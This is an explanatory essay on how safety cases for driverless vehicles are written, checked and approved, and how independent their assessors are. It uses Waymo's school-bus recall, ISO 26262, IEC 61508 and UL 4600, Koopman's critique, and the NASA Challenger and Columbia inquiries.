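# Independence and resourcing of safety assessment for autonomous vehicles and similar systems

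## What is a safety case, and who writes, checks and approves it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that build driverless cars write safety cases to justify putting an automated driving system (ADS) on public roads. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least within defined conditions. Other people check the argument, and someone then decides whether the cars may run. Standards bodies, accident investigators and regulators have taken different approaches to the question of how much the argument's quality depends on the independence, power, number and skill of the people who check it.

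Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace the safety case to 1989, when rules on major accident hazards began to require a written safety report from the British chemical industry. Safety cases became common among developers of driverless cars after 2020, when the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Carmakers used to make their case by gathering the documents that various standards require. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that this is no longer enough for an automated driving system, because somebody has to explain how the documents together show that the system is safe. International regulation already makes such an argument a condition of type approval, the official clearance that many countries require before a new vehicle model goes on sale.

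### A small safety case

Wagner and Carlan describe three parts of a safety case: claims about the system, evidence, and a rationale that connects the two. The people writing the case split each claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each directly. The short safety case below is invented, but the events used to test it are real. It concerns driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, where state law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its flashing red lights and stop arm.

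| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The taxi is acceptably safe around stopped school buses on Austin streets | The two claims below |
| Software claim | The software recognises a stopped bus with active signals and holds the taxi still until the signals end | Simulated encounters, track tests with a real bus, recordings from the road |
| Remote-staff claim | When the software is unsure and consults a person at a remote centre, that person answers correctly | Training records, and a sample of past answers that a second person compared with the video |

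The rationale is that a taxi can wrongly pass a bus only if the software errs alone or a person misdirects it. A reviewer might dispute even that, because a parked lorry could hide the bus until the taxi is too close to stop.

Real safety cases have many more layers. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) split their top claim into two parts, safety within the conditions the developer designed the system for and safety when the system goes outside them. They also call for a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is good enough. UL defines the item under assessment as the vehicle plus all other support that contributes to safety, so the case should cover remote staff as well as parts of the vehicle such as the brakes.

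On 12 January 2026, a taxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped for a school bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The software sent a prompt to a remote agent in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account, but its findings are still preliminary. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

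Safety engineers call a fact that undermines a claim a defeater. Whether this one defeats the remote-staff claim depends on the claim's wording. One wrong "No" disproves a claim that agents always answer correctly. If the claim allows one wrong answer in a thousand, a single error proves little, but supporting the claim takes a large sample. When a sample of *n* answers contains no errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and 300 would support only a rate of one in a hundred. These figures assume that the sampled encounters resemble the ones the taxis will meet.

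The word "acceptably" is a weaker point in the top claim because it doesn't set a standard. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so a company that promises to be safer than human drivers could fail to show that this taxi was acceptably safe and still keep its promise. Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input that the safety case has to take from elsewhere.

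### From the test engineer to the regulator

Test engineers receive a requirement, here that the taxi stays stopped until the bus's signals end, and decide which encounters to stage and on which version of the software. The version matters because an update can change how existing features behave. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an example. Waymo's software already contained features to stop its cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users would do. In combination with the existing features, this change could cause a taxi waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was in the way and move off. Passed bus tests from July, however numerous and genuine, would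 therefore have been poor support for the software claim in September.

The safety team builds the argument from the test results. It chooses the claims, judges whether the evidence supports them, and should look for defeaters. It can leave out a hazard, or end up choosing claims because the available tests support them. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, tries to guard against this. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the company's evaluation methods lead the team that writes the case. The owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and another employee reviews it for bias. The paper argues that separate authorship helps to expose defeaters and reduces confirmation bias, but it does not measure the effect.

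Waymo's safety case also has a slightly different purpose from the miniature above. The company judges each software release against twelve criteria, including simulated collision avoidance, predicted crash rates and compliance with traffic rules. The safety case is meant to show that this process is sound, so a bad release can be approved while the case still looks convincing.

An independent assessor judges safety work that someone else produced and has no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. Standards recognise several formal degrees of independence. Assessors' work varies widely. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, says that the assessor need not come from outside the company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team make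 the substantive technical assessment. In the bus example, an assessor could do this audit faultlessly without learning that a new prediction method had changed how the taxi behaves beside a bus.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020), in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, give the assessor a more active part. The developer proposes the tests, the assessor looks for gaps in the list, and the developer then reports a grade for each test: fail, acceptable, fair or good. The authors assume that developers will keep the detailed data to themselves. The assessor repeats a test physically if the developer has no result for it, if the result looks inconsistent, or as a spot check. A worse result than the developer reported counts against the application. At the end the assessor advises a public authority, which decides. The weakness is sampling,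 since a fault that appears only in certain encounters with a bus may never turn up in a handful of track tests.

The release authority is the person or body that decides whether a software version may be used on public roads. At Waymo, the owner of each evaluation method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders, which drafts a recommendation that a Safety Board approves or rejects. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that executives from the safety, engineering and product teams sit on the board. The board can also limit the places, total mileage and pace of the rollout. It can weigh the criteria wrongly, because none formally outranks another and the board combines them by judgement, so a strong crash forecast might make up for a weak result on traffic rules. Favarò and colleagues add that a single event can block a release, and has done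 so.

The bus defect moved up this structure in stages. Field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025. Engineers traced the cause in October, and on 30 October a Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. Every affected car had been running the corrected software for two weeks when the Safety Board reviewed the defect on 2 December. The Board also considered figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall.

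Regulators are the last to review safety, and in the United States they often do so after the fact, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. When Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, NHTSA opened an audit of the company's certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA can still demand extensive information from manufacturers and operators. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to hand over video, test results, a history of design changes and the criteria by which remote staff let a car proceed past a bus. Failure to answer could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

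A regulator's typical mistake is to accept a remedy that does not work. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's remedy for school bus safety violations had worked, since most of the recorded violations came after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times article *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

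All of these people except the regulator and any outside assessor work within the developer's safety management system (SMS), the organisation's formal arrangements for safety. An SMS has four parts:

- Safety policy fixes who answers for what, including who may ground the fleet.
- Risk management finds hazards, such as the stopped bus, and sets controls on them.
- Safety assurance, in the narrow sense the term has here, monitors whether the controls work. The field monitoring that caught the September event belongs to it.
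- Safety promotion covers training and communication, for remote agents among others.

A safety case covers a product, while a safety management system (SMS) covers the organisation behind it. In July 2026 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to require an SMS for autonomous vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

### Independence, authority, resources and competence

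When people ask whether a safety team is "independent", they often also mean to ask about its authority, resources and competence. Reviewers are independent if they did not build the system and are not penalized for saying no. Authority is the power to change a decision. Resources are people, time, money and access to data. Competence is the skill to interpret the data.

The Austin school district had plenty of independence and no authority. By 1 December 2025 it had counted 20 citations against Waymo, and it had already asked the company to keep its taxis away during the hours when children board and leave their buses. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News, in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The NTSB is far better equipped to investigate, but it cannot order a company to do anything either. Its recommendations carry weight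 because transport companies typically adopt them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

Waymo's Safety Board can stop a release and question any expert in the company, but some of its members run the teams whose work it judges.

An assessor who is independent, highly skilled and able to veto a launch can still lack the resources to judge the evidence. In the bus example, suppose such an assessor receives only the grade "good" for the remote staff's answers. Without the video, the assessor cannot tell whether the sample included a bus on the far side of a five-lane road, where the bus stood on 12 January.

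Competence is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The August school-bus defect was in the software that predicts what other vehicles are about to do, and it led taxis that had correctly stopped for a bus to drive on. A reviewer who had full access but did not know that this software mattered to the claim would have spent a month on the wrong tests, checking whether the cameras and software recognised school buses.

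### What makes a safety case good

A good safety case makes true claims, supports them with sufficient evidence, and is updated as the software changes. Its writers and checkers have also looked for counter-evidence. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, assuming they are true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. After the August release, the argument in the miniature was still valid but no longer sound.

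Reviewers cannot directly check whether a claim about future driving is true, so they have to judge it by the evidence, the search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and the date of the tests. Tidy presentation is a poor guide to whether the claim is sound. Many teams draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of boxes and arrows. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that this notation shows an argument's structure but offers little help in judging the quality of the evidence.

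Wagner and Carlan propose a "live" safety case, kept current with links to the latest test results and an indicator for each claim that warns when the claim may be false. For the software claim, a suitable indicator would be the number of times a taxi moves off before a school bus's stop arm folds in. If that number rises, the developer investigates and may have to take the fleet off the road in the meantime.

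The quality of a safety case is separate from the vehicle's safety record, but the two are easily confused. When CBS News asked about the school-bus investigation, Waymo answered that its cars had a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes compared with human drivers. That can be true even if the software claim is false. A similar contrast arose on a larger scale in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the department as citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that kept entering active construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) sets the company's low crash rate against the ban. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, then recalled its software over closed freeway lanes. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no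 collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line also reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026, but their crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven.

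Favarò and colleagues want to consider both overall crash statistics and correct behaviour in single events, and call the choice between them a false one. They are right. One crash does not necessarily invalidate a safety case that accepts some small risk, if crashes stay as rare as predicted. A false claim can also go months without leading to a crash, because the harm it exposes people to is rare. For example, none of the school-bus incidents behind the 2025 recall involved a collision. In one of the violations that the Austin district documented, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

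## What makes a safety assessor independent?

Most safety standards define independence by the assessor's position in an organisation, chiefly whether the assessor reports to the same managers as the people who built the system. The engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Independence and Safety* that this is not enough, because money, friendship or fear of dismissal can sway an assessor whose position looks independent. UL 4600, which he helped to write, takes some of these influences into account, while the older standards mostly leave the company to deal with them.

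### The four levels of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In its second part, on management, ISO (2018) requires a set of checks called confirmation measures. These are reviews of the most important safety documents, an audit of the company's safety processes, and a functional safety assessment, which judges whether the product as a whole is safe in this sense. Each check has one of four levels of independence:

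- I0: the company should do the check but doesn't have to. If it does, the checker must be someone other than the author of the work.
- I1: the company must do the check, and again the checker must be someone other than the author.
- I2: the checker must come from outside the team that did the work and must not report to the same direct superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the department that did the work, as regards management, resources and release authority.

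I0 and I1 therefore demand the same separation between checker and author. They differ only in whether the company may skip the check.

The required level of independence rises with the danger, which engineers rate by giving each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D. The rating combines how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or other people at risk could avoid it. Hazards that need only ordinary quality management get the label QM instead. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct a fault, so some hazards would probably rate higher there than in an ordinary car.

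| Subject of the check | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis (is the product new or modified, and what follows for safety?) | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan, safety concepts, safety analyses, safety case | – | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Test strategy, plan for validating safety | – | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
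| Functional safety audit, functional safety assessment | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

A colleague from the same team may review a safety case up to ASIL B, but at ASIL D the reviewer has to come from another department.

The hazard analysis needs the strictest level of independence whatever the rating, because the ratings come from it. A team that rated a hazard B when it should have been D would also relax the checks on its own later work. For instance, the functional safety assessment would become optional.

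The table requires a safety case's reviewer to be independent only of its authors, while reviewers of most of the other documents must also be independent of the developers and project managers. If a safety department wrote the safety case, one of the vehicle's developers could therefore review it. At ASIL C and D, the functional safety assessment makes up for this gap, because it also covers the safety case and the assessor must be independent of the developers and project managers. At ASIL B the company may skip the assessment, and at ASIL A the standard doesn't call for one.

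The levels also apply only to confirmation measures, not to ordinary verification, where engineers do most of their checking by testing whether each part meets its requirements. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, a standard for aircraft electronics. It lists this omission among the reasons why ISO 26262 achieves lower integrity than DO-254 demands, although it finds ISO 26262 independent enough in process assurance, which checks that engineers followed their plans. The paper came out nine months before the current edition of ISO 26262, which still applies the levels only to confirmation measures.

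The current edition dates from December 2018. A successor has been in preparation since October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute.

### Independent organisations and independent safety assessors

ISO 26262 is adapted from an older standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, including those that shut down chemical plants. IEC 61508 has its own scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The strictest level of independence in the car standard is an independent department, while IEC 61508 adds a stricter level, an independent organisation.

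Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a summary by a company that sells such assessments, gives the minimum independence required of the assessor at each safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 requires an independent person. SIL 2 requires the same, though an independent department is preferable. SIL 3 requires at least an independent department, and preferably an independent organisation. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

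An "independent organisation" need not be another company. Omron, which makes industrial controls, explains that a large firm may be able to use its own staff if they are skilled in risk assessment and belong to a part of the firm with separate management and resources. A small firm, such as a twelve-person start-up where everyone reports to the founder, may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person.

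The second edition of IEC 61508-1, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A 2025 draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), contains a new mandatory annex on independence. The annex has separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment, so it covers the everyday checking that the car standard leaves out. IEC (2026) lists more detailed requirements on competence among the changes.

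Railways and other industries use independent safety assessors (ISAs). The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) defines the role for systems in general. An ISA judges, separately from everyone who designs, develops or operates the system, whether the safety requirements are right for the planned use and whether the system meets them.

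This definition differs from the car standard in ways that would matter for driverless taxis. It requires the same separation however small the hazard. It also covers operating staff, so a manager of the remote centre that answers queries from the taxis could not be the assessor. And an ISA has to judge the requirements themselves. If a developer's requirements for responding to school buses covered only buses in the same lane, an assessor who checked the taxi against them could pass it, but an ISA should object that they are incomplete. The definition does not specify who employs the assessor or how the assessor earns a living.

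### What UL 4600 adds

According to Koopman, UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose any potential conflict of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must have had no part in the engineering, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, which include driverless taxis, an outside body must also accredit the assessor's independence.

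The assessor may still be an employee, but an outside organisation accredited to evaluate assessors must confirm that this employee is independent. That organisation does not have to examine the car.

*F511 Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Confidentiality Undertaking* (2020) is the form on which assessors and experts for UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, disclose their links with any organisation that has or wants UKAS accreditation. The links include training or consultancy they have provided, present and past employers, significant shareholdings, and close friends or relatives in senior posts. They repeat the declaration every year, even when they have nothing to declare.

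Disclosure lets someone else, such as an accreditor, decide whether a conflict of interest matters, but it doesn't remove the conflict. How much it helps depends on whether that person is willing to reject an assessor.

### Competence and incentives

Koopman proposes that a safety review is independent if the reviewers are technically competent to do it and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome", apart from their duty to exercise sound professional judgement. This definition does not mention the reviewers' department.

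Koopman objects that the ISO levels suit a traditional carmaker and take too much for granted. A company that wants approval may pick a reviewer who can't recognize a persuasive but flawed argument. He gives the example of a machine-learning system reviewed by a board whose members know a great deal about operations and system safety but little about machine learning. Although each member may be an expert, the board still can't judge the case.

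The levels also ignore pressure from higher up. Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the sign-off comes on time, and threatens to fire an assessor who refuses and ruin that person's name in the industry. I2 or I3 would exclude this, since the assessor would need a different boss. But Koopman adds that everyone up to the chief executive may be in a similar position, because a late launch can cost the company its next round of funding. Moving the assessor to another department does not help much if both departments report to the same chief executive.

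Koopman is right about what ISO 26262 enforces, but the standard was clearly written with the problem in mind. It requires companies to make sure that people in safety work are competent. A note to the table gives the aim of independence as an unbiased viewpoint and the avoidance of conflicts of interest, though it confines the term to organisational independence. An annex lists signs of a poor safety culture, including rewards that favour cost and schedule over safety, "stacking the deck" when forming review groups, and performance reviews that punish dissent. However, companies may set their own criteria for competence, and they are free to ignore the annex because it is only guidance.

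His own definition also has difficulties. It makes competence part of independence, but an incompetent assessor and a bribed one need different remedies. Joining the two has some justification, since a reviewer who can't follow the evidence has to rely on the developers' explanation of it. But a company told only that its reviewer "is not independent" won't know whether to change the reviewer's pay or find someone who understands neural networks.

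Koopman's definition also depends on what counts as "substantive." Every employee has some interest in the employer's survival, and outside assessors paid by the developer may hope to be hired again. An assessor who will be blamed for an accident but never for a delay has the opposite incentive, to reject everything. That assessor isn't independent under Koopman's definition either, which seems right, but somebody has to decide how strong an incentive can be before it compromises independence.

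### An assessor with share options

Suppose Petra assesses safety cases at a company that makes driverless taxis. She is an expert in driving software and has never worked on the company's vehicle. Her department has its own budget, its head reports to the chief executive, and neither of them decides on releases. Like most of her colleagues, she holds share options, which let her buy 40,000 shares at $10 each.

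If the taxis launch on time, the shares will be worth $35, so her options will be worth 40,000 × ($35 − $10) = $1,000,000. If the launch is late, the price will be $20 and her options will be worth $400,000. If the taxis launch on time and soon cause a terrible accident, the price will fall below $10 and she will get nothing.

Let *p* be the probability of such an accident before she can sell. Approving the safety case is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 to her on average, and refusing is worth $400,000, so approval pays better whenever *p* is below 60%. A launch with a 10% chance of a terrible accident is clearly not acceptably safe, yet approving it would bring Petra $900,000 on average, more than twice what she would get for refusing. She may well refuse anyway. The calculation shows only the direction and size of her financial incentive.

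| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, level I3 | Pass | Her department is separate in management, resources and release authority |
| IEC 61508, independent department | Pass | The same separation, enough for SIL 3 at most |
| IEC 61508, independent organisation | Doubtful | Her department would have to count as an organisation of its own |
| Independent safety assessor | Pass | She takes no part in design, development or operation |
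| UL 4600 | Open | She must disclose the options, and an outside body must then decide whether to accredit her |
| Koopman's definition | Fail | She is competent, but she has a large incentive to say yes |

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Financial independence in the standard depends on who controls the budget for the checking. Petra's department has its own budget, so it could meet that condition even though she personally stands to lose $600,000 from a delay.

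Petra's conflict of interest has little to do with her place in the organisation chart. If she joins an outside consultancy and keeps her share options, she works for an independent organisation but has the same financial incentive as before. This is plausible, because start-ups that are short of cash sometimes pay consultants in shares. If she stays in her current position and the company replaces her options with a fixed salary, her largest incentive disappears.

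Smaller incentives would remain. Petra might hope for promotion to a post in engineering, or fear losing her job if the company runs out of money. A company could give assessors their own career path, with promotions that the head of engineering has no say in, so that they have less reason to hope for a post in engineering. It can do little about the fear of losing a job, which any employee of a company with one product will share.

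### The advantages of closeness

An assessor with no connection to the company has the best incentives but knows less about the company's work. Waymo's faulty August 2025 release included a new prediction method that did not obviously concern school buses. An assessor who regularly had lunch with the prediction team might have heard about the method before the release and wondered what else it would affect. An outsider would have had to find the change in the documents and work out alone that it mattered. Closeness doesn't guarantee that an assessor will catch a problem, since Waymo's own engineers were closer to the work than any assessor and the release still went out.

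Assessors who work near the developers may also hear things that nobody writes down. A developer who is uneasy about a test result might mention it to a nearby colleague long before reporting it to an outside auditor. ISO 26262 gives assessors a right to the relevant information and tools, and to help from the people who did the work, but that right is most useful to assessors who already know what to ask for.

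Assessors need judgement because they can't look at everything. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (2026), which covers a cybersecurity scheme for American defence contractors, cites research by Therrien and Hastings. They found that assessors often have no standard method for choosing which evidence to sample, and rely on their own judgement, their sense of the risk and the complexity of the site. If vehicle assessors work in the same way, which faults they have a chance of finding depends on their knowledge of the system.

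Assessors who are more distant from the developer have more trouble keeping up with new releases. Suppose a developer releases new software every four weeks, and an outside team needs ten weeks to learn and assess the system. By the time the team reports, two newer versions are out. ISO 26262 requires companies to repeat or supplement the relevant checks when the product changes, but the outside team can't catch up unless it works faster or the developer slows down. An assessor who already knew the system might need only a few days to examine each change.

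Expertise is also scarce, and conflict-of-interest rules make it scarcer. The people who best understand driverless cars have mostly worked for companies that make them. Under a list like UKAS's, assessors would have to declare a previous job with the developer or a current job with a competitor as a conflict. Excluding everyone with such a link may leave only assessors who don't know enough. ABB advises industrial companies that the availability of competent in-house staff may decide how they organise their assessments. The shortage extends beyond vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems and lists building the capacity to review those cases among the main challenges.

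An assessor who works closely with the designers may become friends with them, which makes it hard to tell them their work isn't good enough. An assessor who has sat through all the design meetings may also come to share the designers' assumptions, even without any pressure or bad faith. Separate teams also make similar mistakes, so people who work side by side surely can too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently tended to fail together.

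### Keeping help apart from assessment

The usual way to get the benefits of closeness with fewer of its drawbacks is to have different people support the developers and assess their work. Some safety engineers work with the developers every day to find hazards, suggest design changes and write parts of the safety case. Others stay out of the design and judge the result. Koopman applies the same rule to consultants, who may help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but lose their independence if the same team does both.

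A firm can both support developers and assess safety, as long as it does so for different clients. Wagner and Carlan's employer, Edge Case Research, has supported developers of driverless cars and trucks and has assessed the safety of defence systems. It would have a conflict of interest if one of its teams assessed a safety case that the firm had helped to write.

In practice, it is hard to assess a system without also giving advice. An assessor who finds a fault often knows how to fix it, and withholding the fix seems perverse when lives are at stake. The study of defence assessors cites an analysis by Power, who found that auditors often struggle to separate verification from advice. ISO 26262 adds to the difficulty by inviting auditors to recommend improvements. A workable compromise is for assessors to say what the evidence fails to show and leave the remedy to others. For example, an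 assessor could report that there are no tests with the bus on the far side of a five-lane road, but would not recommend lowering the speed at which the software starts looking for stop arms. That is a design decision, and an assessor who makes it will be inclined to defend it at the next assessment.

Separating roles also does little for independence if one person controls both. ISO 26262 lets the project manager double as the safety manager, who plans the safety work and schedules the confirmation measures. A person with a deadline to meet could then schedule the assessment for the last week before launch, when a serious finding would be very disruptive. The standard partly guards against this by letting assessors decide how broadly and deeply to look and what information they need, and by saying they should begin early and continue throughout development. Starting early gives an outsider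 time to learn the system and lets assessors raise objections while the design is still easy to change.

ISO 26262 also lets an independent assessor appoint less independent assistants from close to the project, provided that they don't check their own work. The assessor has to consider whether what they say is biased, and remains responsible for the conclusion. In the school-bus case, an engineer from a neighbouring team could have explained the new prediction method to an outside assessor in an afternoon. Assistants can add to the assessor's expertise but can't replace it, because the assessor has to know enough to notice when an assistant is leaving something out.

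Koopman also suggests making use of the developer's own incentives. If a company may not launch without a favourable independent assessment, managers who want to launch on time have a reason to prepare for it properly, and their bonuses begin to depend on good evidence. How much this achieves depends on what happens when the assessor refuses to give a favourable assessment. The requirement also concentrates the schedule pressure on one person. At Petra's company, several hundred colleagues would need her signature to get the full value of their share options, so it would be even more important that she held no options herself.

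## Why did established safety organisations fail at NASA and in the Nimrod programme?

NASA had safety offices when it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had a completed safety case that an outside adviser had signed off when one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Official inquiries into the three accidents blamed the organisations as well as the hardware, so their reports are useful evidence on whether having safety staff is enough. They can't show how often safety staff fail, because safe flights don't lead to inquiries. The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident and 87 times between the two accidents, with safety offices that the inquiries later found seriously inadequate.

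### Challenger: the safety staff nobody called

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from one of the two solid-fuel boosters through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. In a teleconference the evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching because the rings might not seal in the cold. Their managers overruled them and recommended launching, and Marshall accepted.

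No safety engineer took part in that call. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that nobody had thought to invite one. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. In the chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the commissioners wrote that they had heard hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

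NASA had few safety staff to invite. Its Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20 at headquarters. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. Marshall's safety workforce was shrinking while the number of flights rose. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, and its managers apparently expected routine flights to need less checking. The Presidential Commission thought more flights called for more checking, because they produce more faults to track and each fault may matter for the next launch.

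The reporting lines were also poor. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of Science and Engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors who had to get the shuttles ready for launch. Neither arrangement would meet the strictest level of independence in ISO 26262.

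However, the safety staff also neglected work they could have done without an invitation. On the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of damage to the O-rings in the field joints, which connect the booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had such damage, but nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who was in charge of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the commission that once someone assembled the figures, "the data just jumps off the page".

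That is easier to say in hindsight, but a rough calculation supports Bunn. Excluding Challenger's final flight, at least eight of the fifteen later flights had damage, compared with one of the nine earlier flights. If nine damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, the first nine would have included at most one only about 5% of the time. This doesn't prove that something had changed, but it is a good reason to look for a cause. The commission suspected a safety measure. NASA had raised the air pressure in its leak test from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas.

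At a review in July 1985, Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, was told nearly the opposite: that the higher test pressure would reduce erosion of the rings. By then engineers had used it on four nozzle joints, another type of joint in the booster, and all four had eroded. Marshall's problem reports also described the field joint as having a working backup seal, although NASA had officially listed it since 1982 as having no reliable backup, which meant a single failure could destroy the vehicle. The reports still contained this error five weeks after the accident.

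The safety organisation had even helped to cut off the flow of information. Until 1983, Marshall had to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, submitted the change that ended this requirement for most problems. He later explained that he had wanted to streamline the system. A bigger staff or a better reporting line might not have stopped him.

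### Columbia: the safety staff in the room

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended that NASA set up a central safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created an office under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had carried out only part of the advice. The office set policy but had no direct authority over safety work at the space centres, and the centres and programmes still funded that work.

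The shuttle programme paid for the safety offices that checked it, so it could reduce the checking when money was short, without ordering anyone to keep quiet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the safety offices could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings, they had to either accept the engineers' analysis or argue against people who had more data. One manager at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at the same time.

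About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in the heat shield. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had come to regard foam strikes as an acceptable abnormality, according to The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault*.

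During the flight, a group of engineers tried to estimate the damage. Their computer model relied on tests with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than this one, so they wanted photographs of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have been able to take. NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures, but managers did not pursue them. The managers wanted to know whether there was a mandatory need for the pictures, which the engineers couldn't demonstrate because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was.

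The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers at NASA normally had to show that a flight was safe, but now they had to show that it was unsafe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, and here the refusal to take pictures kept it weak. A safety case is supposed to prevent this by putting the burden on whoever wants to operate the system. Although nobody could simply call off the flight once Columbia was in orbit, a study NASA did at the board's request found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but conceivable if managers had recognised the damage early.

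This time, safety staff attended the engineers' and mission managers' meetings but asked few questions. One safety contractor asked whether the damage analysis was good enough, but did not pursue it after another safety representative said it was. When asked about taking pictures, the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers. NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. It also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for better analysis.

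### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

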